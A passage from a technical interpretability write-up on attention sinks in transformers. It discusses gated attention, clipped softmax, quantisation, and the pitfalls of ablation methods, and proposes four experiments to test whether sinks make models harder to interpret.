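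One reason to use these designs is that they can improve performance. According to Rizwan and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues' gated model scored 58.8 on RULER, a test of retrieving information from long texts, at a length of 128,000 tokens, while the ungated model scored 31.7. In vision models, Fesser and colleagues found that registers raised the scene-labelling score from 0.166 to 0.187, while accuracy at naming objects hardly changed. These improvements don't show whether the models' answers are easier to explain.

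A weaker sink may not directly improve long-text retrieval either. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that first-token attention and uneven recall across a text vary independently. Their evidence is inconsistent, however. They say the gated model favours the end of a 768-token text more strongly than the ungated one does, but their table shows a difference between the end and the beginning of only 0.2 percentage points for the gated model and 15.2 for the ungated one.

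Another reason is quantisation, storing a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and computation. Massive activations make this harder. Suppose a program divides the range from zero to the largest activation into 127 equal steps. If the largest activation is 1,053, each step is 8.3, and an ordinary activation of 1 rounds to zero. If the largest is 94, as in the gated model, each step is 0.74, and the same activation rounds to 0.74. These step sizes are calculated from the reported maximums, and real quantisation methods often treat outliers separately.

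Bondarenko and colleagues had quantisation in mind when they designed clipped softmax in 2023. Fesser and colleagues give its formula, in which $\zeta \ge 1$ and $\gamma \le 0$ are fixed settings and any result outside the range from 0 to 1 moves to the nearest end:

$$A^{\text{clip}}_{ij} = \text{clip}\big((\zeta - \gamma)A_{ij} + \gamma,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

With $\zeta = 1$ and $\gamma = -0.03$, any weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens gives each one 0.01, so clipping sets every weight to zero and the head outputs nothing. An idle head would appear as a row of zeros in the attention map. With only four tokens, at least one weight must be 0.25 or more, so clipping can't set them all to zero.

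Smaller activations could help interpretability indirectly. Researchers leave BOS out of the training data for sparse autoencoders partly because its vector may be much longer than the others. If that vector had an ordinary length, they could include it and look for the features that make heads attend to BOS. But the attention map would be no clearer if the sinks remained.

A new design may also need to preserve the way outliers rescale other values. A no-op sink multiplies the rest of a head's output by $1 - A_{is}$, and when the model normalizes a vector, a massive activation shrinks the other entries. Qiu and colleagues argued in 2026 that this rescaling is essential for training large language models. If they are right, removing the outliers without providing another way to rescale should make training worse. Gates and learned biases both provide another way, which could explain why they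 can replace a sink without increasing the loss.

A design helps interpretability if it lets a researcher explain more of what the model does, so the bracket circuit is stronger evidence than any reduction in first-token attention. Gated attention could support similar work because the input to a gate, $x_i W_\theta$, is a simple sum over the features at one position, whereas an attention score depends on pairs of features at two positions. If each head had a single gate, a researcher could list the features that closed it.

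Using one gate per head may reduce accuracy somewhat. In a separate experiment, Fesser and colleagues trained each model three times and compared the two kinds of gate on naming objects. Models with one gate per head averaged 69.1% accuracy, compared with 69.4% for standard models and 69.5% for models with a separate gate for every entry of the output. On scene labelling, the two kinds of gate scored almost the same, at 0.185 and 0.186.

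## Experiments that could test the competing claims

If a model's answers get worse after researchers remove an attention sink, the sink may have held something the model needed. The damage may also come from heads shifting their attention from the sink to other tokens. Four experiments could help settle what sinks do and whether they make a model harder to interpret. They are proposals based on published methods, so the results described are predictions.

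### Why deleting a sink is a poor test

To delete a sink $s$, researchers usually set its attention weight to zero and rescale the other weights to sum to 1. Fesser and colleagues write the new weights as

$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - A_{is}} \quad (j \ne s)$$

In the earlier five-token example, deleting the sink multiplies each ordinary token's weight by about 102. If the four ordinary tokens have value vectors of length 5 at right angles to one another, their combined contribution grows from 0.025 to 2.5. The increase from these irrelevant vectors is the same whether the sink's own value vector was near zero, constant or informative.

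Deleting a sink and rescaling the remaining attention weights to sum to 1 increases those weights more when the sink had more of the attention. They double if the sink had 0.5 of the attention and grow by a factor of 100 if it had 0.99. A researcher who deleted sinks one at a time could therefore easily conclude that the strongest ones matter most, even if none of them contained any information.

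Weakening a sink has the same problem. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* does this by adding $\log \eta$ to the sink's score, where $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. In the example, $\eta = 0.1$ lowers the sink's weight only from 0.990 to 0.910, but the other weights grow about ninefold.

Setting the sink's value to zero is better than deleting the sink, because it removes the sink's contribution without increasing the other tokens' attention weights. Comparing the two interventions isolates the effect of that increase. In Fesser and colleagues' no-op task, deletion changed the model's output by 0.500 (root mean square) at tokens that needed no update, while zeroing the value changed it by 0.008. At the remaining tokens, where the head hardly used the sink, deletion changed the output by only 0.081. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive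 Models* (2026) also tests interventions one at a time, by penalizing the sink's score, zeroing its value or removing the whole head.

### What to put in place of the value

Replacing an activation with zero is not always neutral. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) compares zero with two other replacements, the average activation and the activation from a randomly chosen input. The Redwood researchers argue that the usual question is whether an activation contains information relevant to the task. Zeros and averages don't test this cleanly, because they can put the model in a state that never occurred in training. The researchers prefer the activation from another input, which has all the usual properties of such activations except a connection to the right answer.

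"Average" is also ambiguous for a sink. Fesser and colleagues used a head's average sink value over many images, while *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* uses the average value over all tokens. If ordinary value vectors have length 5 and a cosine of 0.2 with one another, the average of many of them has length about 2.2, so using it as the value of a no-op sink would make an idle head active.

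With the attention weights fixed, each kind of sink should respond to a different set of replacements:

| Replacement for the sink's value | No-op sink | Sink that broadcasts a constant | Sink that broadcasts information about the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Little change | Damage | Damage |
| Average sink value over many texts | Little change | Little change | Information lost |
| Sink value from another text | Little change | Little change | Answer moves towards the other text's |
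| Ordinary token's value | Damage | Damage | Damage |

No single row separates all three, so an experiment needs at least the first and third. Gao and colleagues describe a related weakness of swapping activations between paired prompts. In one of their tasks, both prompts in a pair used the same variable name, so a swap would have missed the part of the circuit that copies the name. A constant sink is an extreme case. It is the same in every prompt, so a swap would make it look irrelevant even if the model collapses without it.

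### Compensation by later heads

A small effect can also be misleading, because other parts of the model may make up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much the rest of a model compensates when a single head is ablated on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. They found such repair in many later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Possibly 30% of it came from the final normalization, which magnifies what remains when an ablation shortens the residual-stream vector. Zeroing the output of one Pythia-160M head had this effect on every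 token they examined, while replacing it with outputs from other texts had the effect on about 91% of tokens.

In GPT-2's circuit for completing "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three heads copy "Mary" to the output, and the model favors "Mary" over "John" by a margin of 2.57. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three heads changes the margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. To find such backups, the paper measures each head's ablation effect with the main heads present and with them removed, and looks for heads whose effect grows. This method ranked a documented backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

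Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the claim that backup components are dormant. In four models judging whether statements are true or false, they found that the components that seem to compensate already oppose the main signal when the model is intact. This opposition weakens in proportion to the signal. They found this for one task at one answer position, so it may not generalize.

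Their objection to zeroing applies more widely. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 for a true statement and 5 for its false counterpart. Setting both activations to the midpoint, 4, removes the difference. Setting the true statement's activation to 0 exaggerates the difference, because 0 is four times as far from the midpoint as 3 is. A sink's value may likewise combine a large constant with a small part that depends on the text, so zeroing it would mostly change the constant.

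### Causal scrubbing

Redwood's method, causal scrubbing, tests a whole explanation instead of one component. It has three steps:

1. The researcher draws the explanation as a diagram that matches parts of the model with the quantities they supposedly compute.
2. An algorithm replaces each part's activation with one from a random input for which that quantity is the same. Parts that the explanation calls irrelevant can get activations from any input.
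3. It works back from the output to the input in this way and compares the model's loss with the original.

If the explanation is right, the loss should hardly change. An appendix, also titled *Causal scrubbing*, scores the result as the percentage of loss recovered, where 0% is the loss from randomly shuffled predictions. For example, if the original loss is 2.0, the shuffled loss 6.0 and the scrubbed loss 2.4, the explanation recovers 90%.

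The no-op account implies that an induction head's output contains no information about the text when there is no earlier occurrence of the current token to copy from. Researchers could test this by replacing that output with the same head's output at an unmatched position in any other text. A clear rise in loss would mean that the head was passing on information. If loss didn't rise, the head could still be broadcasting a constant, because both outputs would contain it. Redwood acknowledges that the method can't rule out every incorrect explanation.

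### Proposal 1: swap a sink's value between prompts

Fesser and colleagues swapped sink values in vision transformers and toy models. The same test in a language model would show whether a sink stores information about the text.

A heavily attended full stop is a better choice than the first position, whose value can't contain anything about later words. One prompt could begin "The key is in the drawer." and the other "The key is in the basket." Both would then continue with the same filler text and a question about the key.

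Researchers would run the first prompt and, at every layer, replace the full stop's value with the one from the second prompt. They should leave the rest of its vector unchanged, because Wong and colleagues often prevented a secondary sink from forming when they replaced the whole vector of the token that would have become one with an average vector.

If $m$ is the log-probability of "basket" minus that of "drawer", the measure is the share of the difference that the swap transfers:

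$$T = \frac{m_{\text{swapped}} - m_{\text{first}}}{m_{\text{second}} - m_{\text{first}}}$$

General damage would lower both probabilities and leave $T$ near 0, while a stored answer would raise $T$. As controls, researchers could insert the value of a full stop from a text that also mentions the drawer, or the value of an ordinary token. They also need a case where the test should succeed. Zhu and colleagues' method provides one by letting BOS attend to the whole prompt, so that the sink contains information by design.

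The no-op account predicts that $T$ stays near 0 and that zeroing the value is harmless. A constant broadcast would also leave $T$ near 0, but zeroing the value would be harmful. If full stops store summaries, $T$ should be clearly positive.

Researchers should run the test twice, once with later attention weights frozen at their original values and once with them free to change. An effect that appears only when the weights can change would support the tagging account of Zhang and colleagues, in which a sink's value influences where later heads attend.

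The main confound is that later tokens can read "drawer" directly. A possible remedy, based on Gong and colleagues' approach, is to measure the full stop's effect again after swapping the values at "drawer" as well. In an invented example, $m$ is −4 for the first prompt and 4 for the second. Swapping the full stop alone might give −3.9, swapping the word alone 2, and swapping both 4. Swapping the full stop would then raise $m$ by 0.1 when the word is intact but by 2 when the word has also been swapped.

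A reliably positive $T$, well above the controls, would refute the claim that this sink contains no information about the text. If $T$ stayed near 0 even after the word's values were swapped, but the test still worked on Zhu and colleagues' modified BOS, that would refute the claim that the full stop stores this fact in a form the model uses.

### Proposal 2: train matched models with and without sinks

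Gao and colleagues reported that a learned sink bias makes attention circuits cleaner. Researchers could test this directly by training language models on the same data with four kinds of attention: ordinary softmax, a learned sink bias, one gate per head that depends on the input, and one gate per head that ignores it. The last is a control, because it adds a gate but can't switch a head off at particular positions. Each kind would need several training runs, because sink strength can vary widely from run to run.

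The comparison would use three measures:

- **Circuit size.** Gao and colleagues' procedure finds the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15 on each of 20 tasks, then averages the number of connections. The count must include connections into a gate, or gated models would look simpler than they are.
- **Faithfulness.** Causal scrubbing would show how much of the loss the description of each circuit recovers.
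- **Feature quality.** Researchers would train sparse autoencoders on every position, including the first, and test whether descriptions of their features predict when those features are active in new text.

All models should receive the same search effort. Gao and colleagues ran up to 256 pruning jobs for each combination of model and task, and the early results were poor.

If sinks make circuits harder to read, the models with a sink bias or an input-dependent gate should have smaller and more faithful circuits at equal loss, and the control should resemble ordinary softmax. If sinks are harmless defaults, the differences should be small. Gating may do worse than the bias, since it increased broadcast-like sinks in Fesser and colleagues' vision models.

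The amount of training is the main confound. Gao and colleagues found that more training data lowered the loss but generally made circuits larger. If gated models reach a given loss sooner, they could have smaller circuits because they trained for less time. Researchers would have to train models with each kind of attention at several widths and durations, and test whether the kind of attention still affects circuit size after accounting for width and training time.

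The claim that replacing sinks makes models easier to interpret would fail if the new designs showed no advantage on any of the three measures. If the control showed an equally large advantage, something other than the missing sinks would be responsible.

### Proposal 3: predict ablations from attention maps

Whether sinks make attention maps misleading depends partly on how readers interpret them. An experiment could test this by showing readers a prompt, the model's answer and maps of two heads, then asking which head's removal would change the answer more. In a second set of questions, readers would make the same judgment about two words within one head. The readers could be people who know how attention works, or language models given each map as a table.

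Each reader would see one of four displays:

| Display | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Sink shown | The original weights |
| Sink hidden | The other weights, rescaled to sum to 1 |
| Norm-corrected | Each weight multiplied by the length of its transformed value |
| No map | Only the prompt and the answer |

The measure is the share of correct choices, which would average 50% if readers guessed. Accuracy on the display without a map shows how much readers can infer from the text alone.

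If sinks only clutter the attention map, hiding them should help readers with both kinds of question. If sink weight indicates that a head is idle, hiding that weight should help less, or even hurt, when readers compare heads, because an idle head and an active one can look identical once the remaining weights are rescaled. Norm correction should work best for no-op sinks, but it may mislead readers when a sink broadcasts a constant vector that has a large norm but doesn't affect the answer.

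The main confound is the choice of ablation. If researchers delete positions and rescale the rest, the sink will usually seem the most important word, which favours the original map. If they set values to zero, they remove exactly the vectors whose lengths the norm-corrected map displays, which could favour that map instead. Researchers should therefore determine the correct answers by swapping in activations from other texts, then check whether other ablation methods rank the displays in the same order.

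Prior knowledge could also hide a difference, since experts and language models may have already learned to ignore the first column. Questions about sinks in the middle of a text would reduce this effect.

If readers answered those questions as accurately with the original weights as with the norm-corrected ones, the claim that sinks mislead readers would be wrong, at least for this use. If hiding sinks lowered accuracy, that would be evidence against filtering them out by default.

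### Proposal 4: match a head's release to a reasoning step

Sink weight could help researchers follow a model's reasoning if a head moves attention away from its sink when the current step depends on an earlier one. The bracket circuit of Gao and colleagues is a precedent, but its head makes only one decision. A harder test would use problems whose steps depend on each other in a known way, such as $a = 3$, $b = a + 4$, $c = 9$, $d = b + 2$. Computing $d$ requires the line for $b$ but not the line for $c$.

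Let a head's release be $1 - A_{is}$, the attention it doesn't give to the sink. The weight on step $k$ is then

$$\sum_{j \in k} A_{ij} = (1 - A_{is}) \times \text{share}_k$$

where $\text{share}_k$ is the step's share of the remaining attention. As in the earlier translation example, a map with the sink removed would show only the share.

To find out which step a head used, researchers would replace the values it copies from the line for $b$ with those from a problem where $b$ is 8 instead of 7. If the head supplies that number, the model's answer should move from 9 towards 10. They would then compare how well three quantities predict the size of this shift: the step's share alone, the share multiplied by the release, and the step's distance from the answer.

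If the no-op account is right, including the release should clearly improve the prediction. If the sink itself holds information about a step, a head could use that step without moving its attention off the sink, so a low release would be a poor sign of inactivity.

The main confound is that heads may shift attention away from their sinks at every number or variable name, whether or not the calculation requires an earlier step. Pairs of problems that differ only in the last line, $d = b + 2$ or $d = c + 2$, would control for this by keeping the layout and the kinds of token the same. If a head retrieves the step required, its attention should move from the line that defines $b$ to the line that defines $c$, and so should the effect of swapping that line's values.

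Researchers should also choose heads on one set of problems and test them on another. Among 1,000 heads with no real connection to the steps, about 50 would pass a 5% significance test by chance.

The proposed use of sink weight would fail if release did not improve the prediction on new problems. It would be refuted even more clearly if a head attended almost entirely to the newline at the end of the line for $b$, and swapping that newline's value changed the answer from 9 to 10. The head would then be using information from the step while its attention map made it look idle.
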